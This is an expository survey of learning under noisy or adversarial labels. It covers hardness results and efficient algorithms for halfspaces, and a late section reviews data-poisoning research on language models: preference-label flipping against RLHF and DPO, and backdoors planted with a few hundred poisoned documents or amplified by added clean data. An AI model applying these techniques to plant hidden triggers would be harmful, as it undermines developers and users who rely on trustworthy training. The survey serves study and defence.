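In batch learning with label noise, the factor of two applies only to clean error and requires points with large probability mass. The online gap is in mistakes measured against the revealed labels, and it doesn't require repeated inputs. Two opposite rules disagree on every input, so the adversary can present a new input in each round and still force a deterministic learner to make 2k+1 mistakes.

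Counting mistakes against the target instead nearly closes the gap in this game. If the adversary reveals k passes and k fails, either rule could be the target. The learner's mistakes against the two rules add up to 2k, so no learner can guarantee fewer than k. A deterministic learner can alternate between pass and fail until more than k labels contradict one rule, and then follow the other. The alternation lasts at most 2k+1 rounds, so the learner makes at most k+1 mistakes against the target. Unlike a fixed hypothesis, an online learner can change its answer for the same score from one round to the next.

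The budget matters here because the adversary chooses which labels to falsify. When labels instead flip at random with probability at most γ, below one half, Ben-David and colleagues bound the expected number of mistakes against the target by ln n / (1 − 2√(γ(1−γ))) for a class of n rules. For eleven pass marks and γ = ¼ this is about 18, however many rounds there are. In 10,000 rounds, random noise at that rate falsifies about 2,500 labels, and the learner makes at most 18 mistakes on average. An adversary that chooses which 2,500 labels to falsify can force 2,500 mistakes.

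## What efficient algorithms can guarantee

The limits in the earlier sections don't account for running time, and most of the learners that reach them were designed without regard to it. ERM over the parities on 100 bits chooses among 2¹⁰⁰ rules, and Blanc's learners call an ERM subroutine that may be just as slow. An efficient learner runs in time polynomial in the input length and 1/ε. Under adversarial noise, many classes that are easy to learn from clean labels seem to have no efficient learner unless the inputs are well behaved.

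### A fast search and a slow one

There are 2^(n+1) symmetric functions on strings of n bits, but ERM over them takes a single pass through the data. Diochnos describes a method that counts the two labels separately in each layer (the strings with the same number of ones) and gives the layer its majority label. For strings of 10,000 bits, this takes 20,002 counters.

A monotone conjunction labels a string 1 if every bit in a fixed list of positions is 1, as when a bank approves the applicants who pass every check. Angluin and Laird proved that ERM over these rules is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

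Their proof turns vertex cover, a known hard problem, into a training sample. In vertex cover, the task is to choose the fewest points in a network such that every link has a chosen point at one end or both. For example, a network might have four points, with links 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 and 3–4. For each point, the sample contains one string with a zero at that point and ones elsewhere, labelled 1. For each link, it contains five copies of a string with zeros at both ends of the link, labelled 0.

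The conjunction "bits 1 and 3 are ones" is wrong on 0111 and 1101 and right on everything else, because every link has an end at 1 or 3. A conjunction that lists neither end of some link is wrong on all five copies of that link's string, while the conjunction of all four bits makes only four mistakes. The best conjunction therefore lists a smallest vertex cover, so a fast ERM algorithm would find one quickly.

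Conjunctions are still efficiently learnable under random classification noise. With correct labels, a learner can start with every bit in its conjunction and delete any bit that is zero in an example labelled 1. With noise, a single false label could delete a bit that belongs there, so the learner instead compares how often the label is 1 when each bit is zero. Suppose a tenth of the labels flip. Among examples where bit 5 is zero, about 10% will be labelled 1 if bit 5 is in the true conjunction. If bit 5 is not in it, and a quarter of these examples should be labelled 1, about 30% will be.

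An adversary that chooses the labels can distort any of these rates. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is right on 51% of the examples, even when some conjunction is right on 99% of them.

### Halfspaces with arbitrary inputs

A halfspace, or linear classifier, takes a weighted sum of an input's features and gives the label 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. Every conjunction is a halfspace. For example, bits 1 and 3 are both 1 exactly when x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2. When the labels have no noise, linear programming finds in polynomial time a halfspace that fits the data. In 1996, Avrim Blum and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for learning halfspaces with random classification noise, according to *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025).

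The NP-hardness result for conjunctions applies only to learners whose hypothesis is a halfspace. Later results cover every kind of hypothesis but need stronger assumptions. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, assumes that no efficient algorithm can refute random K-XOR formulas. Such a formula is a long random list of equations, each specifying whether the sum of K chosen bits is odd or even. Refuting it means telling it apart from a list in which some assignment of the bits satisfies nearly every equation. Under this assumption, no efficient learner on inputs of n bits can guarantee an error of 1/2 − 1/n^c, for any c > 0, where random guessing achieves 1/2. This holds even when some halfspace is wrong on only 0.1% of the labels.

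*Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from an assumption also used in cryptography, that no fast algorithm can approximate the shortest steps in every lattice. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. This assumption is weaker than assuming that random instances are hard, because it holds if even one family of lattices is hard.

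Tiegel's proof uses inputs that lie in thin parallel layers, with labels that alternate from one layer to the next. To anyone who doesn't know the direction in which the layers are stacked, the data look like Gaussian inputs with coin-toss labels, and an algorithm that could tell the difference would solve the lattice problems. A polynomial that changes sign between layers gets almost every label right. It becomes a halfspace if the learner treats products of features as new features, just as the circle a² + b² = 1 is a straight line in a² and b². Some halfspace therefore fits nearly perfectly, but no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing.

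One way around these results is to assume a margin, meaning that the best halfspace keeps most examples at least a distance γ from its boundary. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi) uses an online learner like the one in the previous section, which makes at most about 1/γ² mistakes on data with a margin. The algorithm repeatedly gives this learner a random example that its current halfspace misclassifies. If that halfspace makes at least twice as many errors as the best one, the best halfspace classifies at least half of those examples correctly. If the mistake bound is 20, all 20 corrections agree with the best halfspace with probability at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, so the algorithm restarts the learner a few million times and keeps the best result. At γ = 0.1 the mistake bound is of order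 100, which by the same calculation requires about 2¹⁰⁰ restarts.

### Polynomial regression

The other way is to assume something about the distribution of inputs, usually that each feature is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian. Under this assumption, Adam Kalai, Adam Klivans, Yishay Mansour and Rocco Servedio gave the first efficient algorithm that reaches OPT + ε for any fixed ε.

Each label y is −1 or +1. The learner uses linear programming to find the polynomial p of degree k that minimises the average of |y − p(x)| on the sample. It then predicts +1 wherever p(x) is above a threshold chosen to minimise mistakes on the sample.

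Suppose every halfspace has a polynomial of degree k that differs from it by at most ε on average. With labels of ±1, the best halfspace differs from the label by 2 on an OPT fraction of examples, so the polynomial near it is within 2·OPT + ε of the labels on average. The learner finds a polynomial p that is at least as close. If we draw a threshold at random between −1 and 1, the probability of misclassifying an example x with label y is at most |y − p(x)|/2. The average error is then at most OPT + ε/2, and some threshold does at least that well.

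The running time is about d^k for inputs with d features and polynomials of degree k, and halfspaces need a degree of order 1/ε². At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the degree is 100, and a polynomial of that degree in only ten variables has about 47 trillion coefficients.

For other classes, the required degree depends on the Gaussian surface area Γ, which measures the size of a rule's boundary, weighted towards regions where inputs are common. From 2008, the standard bound was of order Γ²/ε⁴. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* improves this to Γ²/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. At ε = 0.1, that lowers the exponent of the running time by a factor of about 100. For an intersection of k halfspaces, the degree is now of order (log k)/ε².

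### Statistical queries and noisy parities

Much of the evidence that no faster method exists comes from the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced. In the version used here, a learner sees only averages of functions with values between −1 and 1, each accurate to within a tolerance τ. Estimating such an average from data takes about 1/τ² examples. Most known learning algorithms can work this way, so a lower bound in this model rules out most known techniques, though not every algorithm.

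Parities show how such a bound arises. Suppose the target is one of the 2¹⁰⁰ parities on 100 random bits and τ is 2⁻²⁵, which corresponds to about 10¹⁵ examples. The squared correlations of any one function with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 2⁵⁰ parities can shift a query's average by more than τ. For all the others, the value that coin-toss labels would give is an acceptable answer. That answer eliminates at most 2⁵⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, so the learner needs about 2⁵⁰ queries.

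When all labels are correct, a different kind of algorithm, Gaussian elimination, learns parities easily. Each example gives a linear equation for whether some of the unknown bits add up to an odd or even number, and about 100 independent equations are enough to find the bits. Noise ruins this method because elimination adds equations together, so their errors accumulate. If each label is independently false with probability 0.1, the sum of 50 equations is correct with probability only about 50.0007%.

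By Hoeffding's inequality, ERM identifies the parity with probability above 99% from about 930 examples, but it has to compare 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers the secret parity with constant probability. If the parity involves only k of n bits, trying every set of k bits takes about n^k time. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no known algorithm runs in time n^o(k), even with unlimited examples.

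Majority votes connect halfspaces to parities. The rule "more ones than zeros" is a halfspace, and on 101 random bits it matches the parity of all the bits about 54% of the time. An agnostic learner for halfspaces with a small enough ε must therefore do better than chance on parity labels. According to Tiegel, Kalai and colleagues concluded that, for any β > 0, a learner that runs in time d^O(1/ε^(2−β)) on random bits would solve noisy parities in roughly 2^(d^(1−β/2)) time, much faster than any known method.

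Under the statistical query bound for Gaussian inputs, a learner needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance as small as d^(−Ω(1/ε²)). Tiegel obtains nearly the same exponent for all algorithms under the lattice assumption. Huang and Juba (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* that no polynomial-time learner reaches OPT + 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) for any c > 0 if Learning With Errors takes nearly exponential time. Learning With Errors is a relative of noisy parities that replaces odd and even with remainders modulo a larger number. A 2023 result had shown the same limit for halfspaces in general, and Huang and Juba show that it holds even if the boundary must pass through the origin.

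### Localisation

These lower bounds apply to learners that must come within ε of OPT. A learner that only needs error at most C·OPT + ε, for some constant C, can be much faster. *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with this guarantee for halfspaces through the origin, when the inputs have any log-concave distribution with mean zero and unit variance in every direction. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave. Examples include Gaussian and exponential distributions and the uniform distribution on a convex body.

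Finding the boundary that makes the fewest mistakes is computationally hard, so practical methods minimise a convex substitute such as the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ). This loss penalises a mistake more the farther the example is from the boundary. With τ = 1, a false label at distance 3 adds 4 to the true boundary's loss, as much as four examples that lie exactly on the boundary. An adversary can therefore tilt the learned boundary by flipping a few distant labels.

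Localisation keeps the adversary from using distant labels. Two boundaries at a small angle disagree mostly on inputs that lie close to both of them, so a learner with a roughly correct boundary can ignore the rest:

1. Find a starting boundary with a moderate error, for instance 8%.
2. Keep only the examples in a band around the current boundary, with a width proportional to the current error.
3. Minimise the hinge loss inside the band, with τ reduced in proportion to the width, over boundaries at a small angle to the current one.
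4. Narrow the band around the new boundary and repeat.

Suppose the band holds four times as many inputs as the current boundary gets wrong. In the first round, the boundary is wrong on 8% of inputs, so the band holds 32%. If the new boundary is wrong on a tenth of the band, those mistakes make up 3.2% of all inputs. Mistakes outside the band might add 0.8%, for a total of 4%. A fixed accuracy inside the band is thus enough to halve the overall error. But the adversary can use its whole budget inside the band. For η = 0.1%, the rounds go as follows.

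| Round | Clean error before | Share of inputs in the band | Most false labels in the band | Clean error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 32% | 0.3% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 16% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 8% | 1.25% | 1% |
| 4 | 1% | 4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 1% | 10% | |

If refitting tolerates 5% false labels, the learner stops after the fifth round with an error of 2.5η. The factor of four and the 5% are illustrative, and the theorem guarantees only that some constants work. If C were 10, the guarantee would be no better than random guessing once OPT reached 5%.

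Because only labels in the band matter, a learner that can choose which inputs to have labelled needs very few labels. *On the Power of Localized Perceptron* (Shen, 2021) gives a version that halves the angle to the target in each phase. It looks at about d/ε inputs but requests labels for only about d of them, up to powers of log(1/ε). Awasthi and colleagues also handle malicious noise, by reducing the weight of outliers in each band.

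### Off-centre and combined halfspaces

A boundary through the centre of a log-concave distribution leaves a sizeable share of inputs on each side. A halfspace that labels only 1% of inputs positive is harder to learn, because noise that is rare overall may be common among those few inputs. If OPT is 0.01%, false labels could make up 1% of the labels on the positive side. Until 2026, the best efficient learner for general halfspaces under log-concave inputs had an error of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1% in this example, which is no better than labelling every input negative.

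Zheng (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals*, replaces that bound with C·OPT + ε in polynomial time. The learner first estimates the mean and spread of the inputs labelled as passes, using a method that tolerates a few false passes. It then builds a region holding perhaps 5% of all inputs, including a good part of the true passes. False labels make up at most 0.2% of the region, and the target is balanced enough there for a learner of the earlier kind to reach an error of C·0.2%. Zheng then shows that two halfspaces that rarely disagree in the region also rarely disagree elsewhere. Their overall disagreement is at most a constant times 5% of their disagreement in the region, so the overall error is again at most a constant multiple of 0.01%. If OPT were closer to 1%, failing everyone would already give an error within a constant multiple of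 OPT.

*Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026), from the same month, gives a slightly weaker bound for single halfspaces, but its method covers many more classes. A multi-index model is a rule that depends on the input only through a few weighted sums of its features, such as a bank's rule that an applicant must meet a minimum on each of two scores. For any function of a constant number of halfspaces, the method achieves error (1+c)·OPT + ε for any fixed c > 0, in time polynomial in d and slightly more than polynomial in 1/ε. The only earlier method for the general case, and even for two halfspaces with uncorrupted labels, was polynomial regression, which takes time d^(2^poly(1/ε)) under log-concave inputs.

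The learner divides the space into convex regions and looks in each for a low-degree polynomial that predicts the labels slightly better than chance. It then combines many of these weak predictors into a strong one. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because c has to stay fixed as ε shrinks.

### Massart noise

Under Massart noise with flip probabilities of at most η, the best-known guarantee for efficient learners with arbitrary inputs is still a noisy error of η + ε. If every label flips with probability exactly η, then OPT is η, so the guarantee is within ε of optimal and implies a clean error of at most ε/(1−2η). But if the labels of 1% of inputs flip with probability 0.4 and the rest never flip, OPT is 0.4% while the guarantee is 40% + ε. Lower bounds in the statistical query model, and since 2022 also bounds based on Learning With Errors, suggest that efficient learners cannot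 do much better for arbitrary inputs.

When the halfspace has a margin γ, earlier efficient algorithms needed about 1/(γ⁴ε³) examples for this guarantee. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) and *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) both reduce this to about 1/(γ²ε²). At γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 40,000 examples instead of 80 million. A learner with unlimited computing time would need about 2,000, and there is evidence that efficient learners cannot close this gap.

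With Gaussian inputs, halfspaces are much easier to learn under Massart noise than under adversarial noise. Under Massart noise, the target agrees with most labels in every region, however small, so the current halfspace must be wrong somewhere in any region where most labels contradict it. An adversary who chooses labels freely can create such regions even where the current halfspace is correct. For boundaries through the origin, learners reach error OPT + ε under Massart noise in polynomial time. For general halfspaces, the best running time is d^Θ(log(1/ε)), which matches a statistical query lower bound. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the exponent is about 5, compared with 10,000 for polynomial regression.

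### Checking the assumptions

All of these guarantees can fail if the inputs do not have the assumed distribution. A testable learner, introduced in 2023, checks its data and either rejects them or returns a hypothesis. Any hypothesis it returns has noisy error at most OPT + ε with high probability, whatever the distribution. If the assumption holds, the learner rarely rejects the data.

A learner only has to check the properties of Gaussian data that its proof uses. It doesn't have to verify that the data are exactly Gaussian, which no learner can do in many dimensions. The properties are usually moments, the averages of low-degree polynomials. For a standard Gaussian feature, the average of x² is 1 and that of x⁴ is 3. A feature that is always +1 or −1 passes the first check but fails the second, because its average x⁴ is 1.

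Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, give a learner that tests the noise as well as the inputs. It finds a candidate halfspace and cuts the space into thin stripes parallel to its boundary. In each stripe it checks the number of inputs, their moments, and whether the labels agree with the candidate as consistently as Massart noise implies. For a fixed η, it runs in time d^polylog(1/ε), while the only earlier method, a learner for arbitrary labels, needed d^O(1/ε²). For adversarial labels, the framework of Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma gives a polynomial-time testable learner whose error is within logarithmic factors of OPT, if the log-concave distribution is known. The best previous error was of order √OPT, even for Gaussian inputs.

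### When the inputs are corrupt too

Polynomial regression can withstand any false labels, but a single false input can ruin it. A polynomial of degree 10 can reach about 10²⁰ at a distance of 100 from the origin, so one example that far out can outweigh all the others. Researchers therefore long believed that polynomial approximation protects only against label noise.

*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that regression also works against nasty noise if the learner filters its data first. The filter searches for a low-degree polynomial whose average on the data is far larger than expected under the known input distribution, and removes the points where that polynomial is largest. It repeats this until no such polynomial is left. The remaining false inputs can do little harm, and regression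 reaches a clean error of 2η + ε, where 2η is the limit for deterministic learners under nasty noise.

For a fixed ε, the running time matches the best known for label noise alone. For intersections of k halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, it is d^O(log k). Earlier methods with this accuracy needed polynomials that bound the target from above and below, which made them exponentially slower for intersections of halfspaces and some other classes. As the class with the hidden key showed, seeing and replacing inputs can give an adversary a large advantage over efficient learners that know the distribution. It gives no such advantage for classes that low-degree polynomials approximate well.

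The same filter also works against an adversary that adds more examples than there are honest ones, as long as the class has the stronger, two-sided approximations. If the additions double the size of the data and the best rule disagrees with 3% of all the labels, the learner's error on honest examples is at most 6% + ε. Monotone functions, whose label never drops from 1 to 0 when a bit changes from 0 to 1, lack such approximations. Klivans and colleagues prove that learning them under this much contamination takes a number of examples exponential in d, while they can be learned in time 2^Õ(√d) under nasty noise at a small rate.

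## Corrupted labels and human feedback in trained models

The neural networks that most people use lack the proofs that the learners in the previous sections have, so researchers deliberately corrupt the networks' training data and measure what changes. According to the worst-case theory, an adversary that chooses which labels to falsify causes error that more examples cannot remove, while random flips at the same rate only raise the number of examples that ERM needs.

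### Random, chosen and human label errors

Attacks on image classifiers have so far shown a smaller gap. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, report that a constant number of flipped labels can greatly increase the error of simple classifiers such as logistic regression, but that flipping a small share of the labels has reduced the test accuracy of neural networks surprisingly little. On some datasets, chosen flips lowered it about as much as random ones. These results cover only the attacks that researchers have tried. The two-target argument also applies to neural networks, but it assumes the worst target and the worst distribution, and an adversary may do much less damage on a real dataset.

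Random flips do more harm when measured by adversarial risk, the probability that an input lies within a small distance of one that the classifier gets wrong. In ERM over a small class, the correct labels outweigh random false ones. A large network can fit every training label, including the false ones, so an attacker who can alter an input slightly only has to move it close to the nearest falsely labelled training point. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random flips cause at least half the adversarial risk of the worst possible placement, provided that inputs may move twice as far and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. In a large sample, random false labels land near almost every common kind of input, so an adversary can do little more harm by choosing where to place them.

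Paleka and Sanyal compared human labelling errors with random ones, using versions of two standard image collections in which three people labelled every image and the majority decided. The majority was wrong on about 9% of the images in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and on about 40% in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. For each collection, they trained one network on the human labels, one on the original labels, and one on labels with random errors at the same rate as the human ones. On both collections, the network trained with random errors had a higher adversarial risk than the one trained on human labels. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

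The probable reason is that people mislabel unusual images. Paleka and Sanyal checked this with a memorisation score, which measures how much worse a network does on an image when that image is left out of training. Images that people had mislabelled scored higher than average, so few other images resemble them.

Suppose half of all inputs fall into 10 common groups and the other half into 1,000 rare ones, and the sample is only somewhat larger than the number of common groups. If label errors occur only in the rare groups, they affect few of those groups, and a classifier can fit every label with an adversarial risk of order 10/1,000, or 1%. Errors spread evenly at the same overall rate also affect the common groups and put a constant share of all inputs at risk. The comparison covers only images and one kind of harm, and it does not show that people's errors are mild when many people share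 a misconception.

### Flipped preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used to train chatbots, people see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In both methods, flipping a label swaps the preferred and rejected answers.

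An adversary can concentrate these flips, as it did with the results at score 7 in the exam. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) analyses flips limited to comparisons about one topic, which make the reward model's scores for that topic wrong.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive a lower bound on the number of flips that an attacker needs to steer DPO to a chosen target behaviour. They study a simplified model with fixed features and one layer of weights. Let g be the gradient of the honest training loss at the attacker's target, which measures how strongly the honest comparisons pull the model away from it. One flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, where β is a constant of the training method, so

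number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

If ‖g‖ is 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so doubling the dataset with more comparisons of the same kind roughly doubles ‖g‖ and raises the minimum to about 200 flips. It is therefore natural to state this attacker's budget as a fraction of the dataset. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons, instead of flipping old ones, must add a number proportional to the size of the dataset.

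The attacker often cannot achieve the minimum, because a combination of flips that produces the target may not exist. The attacker has more options when the dataset is large and the reward model represents each answer with few features, because many sets of flips then have the same total effect and some of them are small. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that an attacker can often replace one set of flips with a smaller set that yields the same reward model.

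There are few measurements on full language models. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment on RLHF by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to plant a universal backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, and a universal one works regardless of the rest of the prompt.

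*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence in which the learner removes the K comparisons whose flips could do the most damage, where K is the attacker's budget. The learner can rank the comparisons without knowing which labels are false, because a flip only reverses the sign of the difference between the two answers. If 500 of 10,000 comparisons may be false and every comparison has the largest possible effect, 2β, the guarantee limits the error in the average gradient to about 0.31β. Ordinary DPO, with no defence, has an error of at most 500 × 2β/10,000 = 0.1β. The closed-form guarantee is never better than this simple bound, because removing honest comparisons also distorts training. The evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments on three preference datasets, where removal helped most when the attacker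 had concentrated its flips on the comparisons with the largest effect.

### A fraction or a count

In pre-training, a language model first learns from a huge body of text. As that text grows, it soon becomes unrealistic to assume that an attacker controls a fixed fraction of it. Earlier experiments assumed 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens (word fragments) for a model trained on 260 billion.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much poisoned data an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but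 failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

The result also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. How often the trigger worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern.

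These attacks insert whole documents, so they resemble malicious noise more than label noise. An adversary that can only flip labels cannot put a trigger into the training inputs. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training, but in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened them.

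A near-constant count does not contradict the bounds in the earlier sections, which concern average error over the honest distribution. A trigger that never appears in honest text has probability zero under that distribution, so a model can misbehave on every input containing the trigger without changing its average error. Adding honest data does not help either, because none of it contains the trigger. By contrast, if a loan applicant falsified a fixed number of records for his occupation, enough honest records for that occupation would outnumber them.

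An earlier study, *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), found that larger models are harder to attack. A backdoor worked fully on LLaMA-7B when 3% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, but LLaMA-13B needed at least 5% and LLaMA-30B at least 10%. All three models learned from the same dataset, so the number of poisoned examples rose along with the percentage. The result therefore conflicts with that of Souly and colleagues on the effect of model size, but it provides little evidence about whether clean data dilutes an attack. The 2023 experiment also used a more complicated trigger, spread over several parts of the prompt.

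Adding clean data can make an attack stronger. Clarke and colleagues kept a set of poisoned examples fixed and added clean examples of the same kind. The table shows how often the planted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

| Model and planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate without them | Rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answers in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
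| Qwen3-8B, writes like a person of the 19th century | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Small digit classifier, reads other digits as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Only the digit classifier learned from clearly false labels. Its poisoned examples were images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7, and the test used patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Without clean images of 0 to 4, the network could fit the label 7 using either the digit or the patch. With them, it had to use the patch. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the amount of clean data alone does not explain the rise.

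Clarke and colleagues describe the mechanism with a small regression model. The strength of the planted behaviour, between 0 and 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q·N))

where P is the number of poisoned examples, N the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, says how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. With only 500 poisoned examples and the same clean data, L is 0.25. A minimum count is therefore necessary, and clean data cannot replace it.

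In the German experiment, the attack on Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. Extra clean data weakened the attack once a training batch held fewer than one poisoned example on average. Clarke and colleagues experimented on two small language models and one tiny classifier, and most of their poisoned data were harmless-looking lists of numbers or bird names. Auditing a dataset in parts may miss such an attack, because a part that seems harmless by itself may plant a backdoor when mixed with the rest.

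The fraction of corrupted data remains the better measure when the damage is to a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled share ε of the pre-training tokens and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, was close to C·ε^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

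If the training objective depended smoothly on ε and had a well-behaved optimum, the exponent a would be 2, and halving the corrupted share would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues explain other exponents with a regression model in which rare examples carry much of the information. In one setting of that model, the exponent is 2/3 when the number of dimensions grows along with the data, and 3/2 when data are plentiful. Cutting the corrupted share by a factor of 100 then reduces the damage about 22-fold with an exponent of 2/3 and 1,000-fold with 3/2.

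### Feedback that misleads on a few contexts

Human feedback may be sound on most prompts and systematically wrong on a few. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, analyses this case with two possible worlds. Their reward functions agree everywhere except on a "hard" set of contexts with probability α. The learner sees contexts drawn at random and may ask for at most n comparisons. Outside the hard set, the answers are coin tosses. Inside it, raters favour the better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Let γ be the average reward that a learner loses by following the best policy for the wrong world. Gaikwad's theorem is that for at least one of the worlds every learner loses at least

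(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε)

The proof bounds how much information a comparison in the hard set gives about which world is real, then uses a standard inequality to get a minimum chance of guessing wrong from that bound.

For α = 1% and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11γ after 1,000 comparisons and less than a ten-thousandth of γ after 10,000. On this reading, learning is slow, but more feedback can overcome the problem. Gaikwad adds that with an oracle to flag the hard contexts, the learner could request comparisons only for those. At these values, the learner would need about 230 comparisons to bring the expected loss down to 1% of γ, and would go through about 23,000 contexts to find them.

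However, the proof does not match the definition of the worlds. Suppose the hard contexts are legal questions with two possible answers, one cautious and one bold. In the first world the cautious answer is better, and raters pick it 60% of the time. In the second world the bold answer is better, but raters still pick the cautious one 60% of the time. The comparisons therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, whereas the proof assumes that they differ.

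The lower bound is true for the worlds as defined, but far too weak. If the two reward functions are mirror images on the hard set, the two-target argument gives a loss of at least γ/2 in one world, however many comparisons the learner collects. The oracle does not help, because a majority vote among the flagged comparisons returns "cautious" every time. The formulas are right if raters lean towards the better answer in both worlds, but then their feedback is weak rather than misleading.

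The stronger conclusion also applies to real training when most raters are wrong about some kind of question and developers have no other evidence, such as trusted labels. The average loss γ may be small, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is therefore at most α, here 0.01. But mistakes on 1% of prompts can matter a great deal if those prompts concern medicine or weapons.

Other parts of Gaikwad's model fit real training less well. Real comparisons outside the hard set are informative, and a trained model generalises from them, which could correct the bias or spread it. Developers can also choose which prompts to get feedback on instead of relying on random ones. Gaikwad assumes a fixed hard set and a constant ε, and proposes experiments but reports none.

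### Errors that nobody chose

An obvious objection to all worst-case analysis of human feedback is that people make mistakes out of ignorance or uncertainty, and no opponent picks those mistakes. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection and tries to answer it. In its model, a user compares two options in each of T rounds, and the user's error in judging their value shrinks with experience. The error in round t is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1.

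Cheng and colleagues prove that the learner's regret, its total loss compared with always offering the best option, can still be of order d·max(√T, T^ρ), where d is the number of dimensions that describe an option. This holds even if the learner knows ρ. With ρ = 0.75 and T = 10,000 rounds, the limit on the error in the last round is a tenth of what it was in the first. Ignoring constants and d, the regret is still 1,000, compared with 100 for a user who makes no such errors, so total error matters even when each late error is small.

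The theorem proves only that some user with shrinking errors is this hard to learn from, so it does not fully refute the reply. That user's errors are small but arranged in the worst way for the learner. The image experiments suggest that real human errors can be arranged in a way that makes learning easier.

Paul Christiano (2016), in *Handling adversarial errors*, defends worst-case design on other grounds, because the learner itself makes mistakes. As in online learning, a good learner can often guarantee that it will make few mistakes in total, but it can't guarantee when they will happen. Developers could look for an alternative to supervised learning, understand supervised learning well enough to predict its errors, or build systems that survive a few errors at the worst possible moments. Christiano thinks the last is the least demanding.

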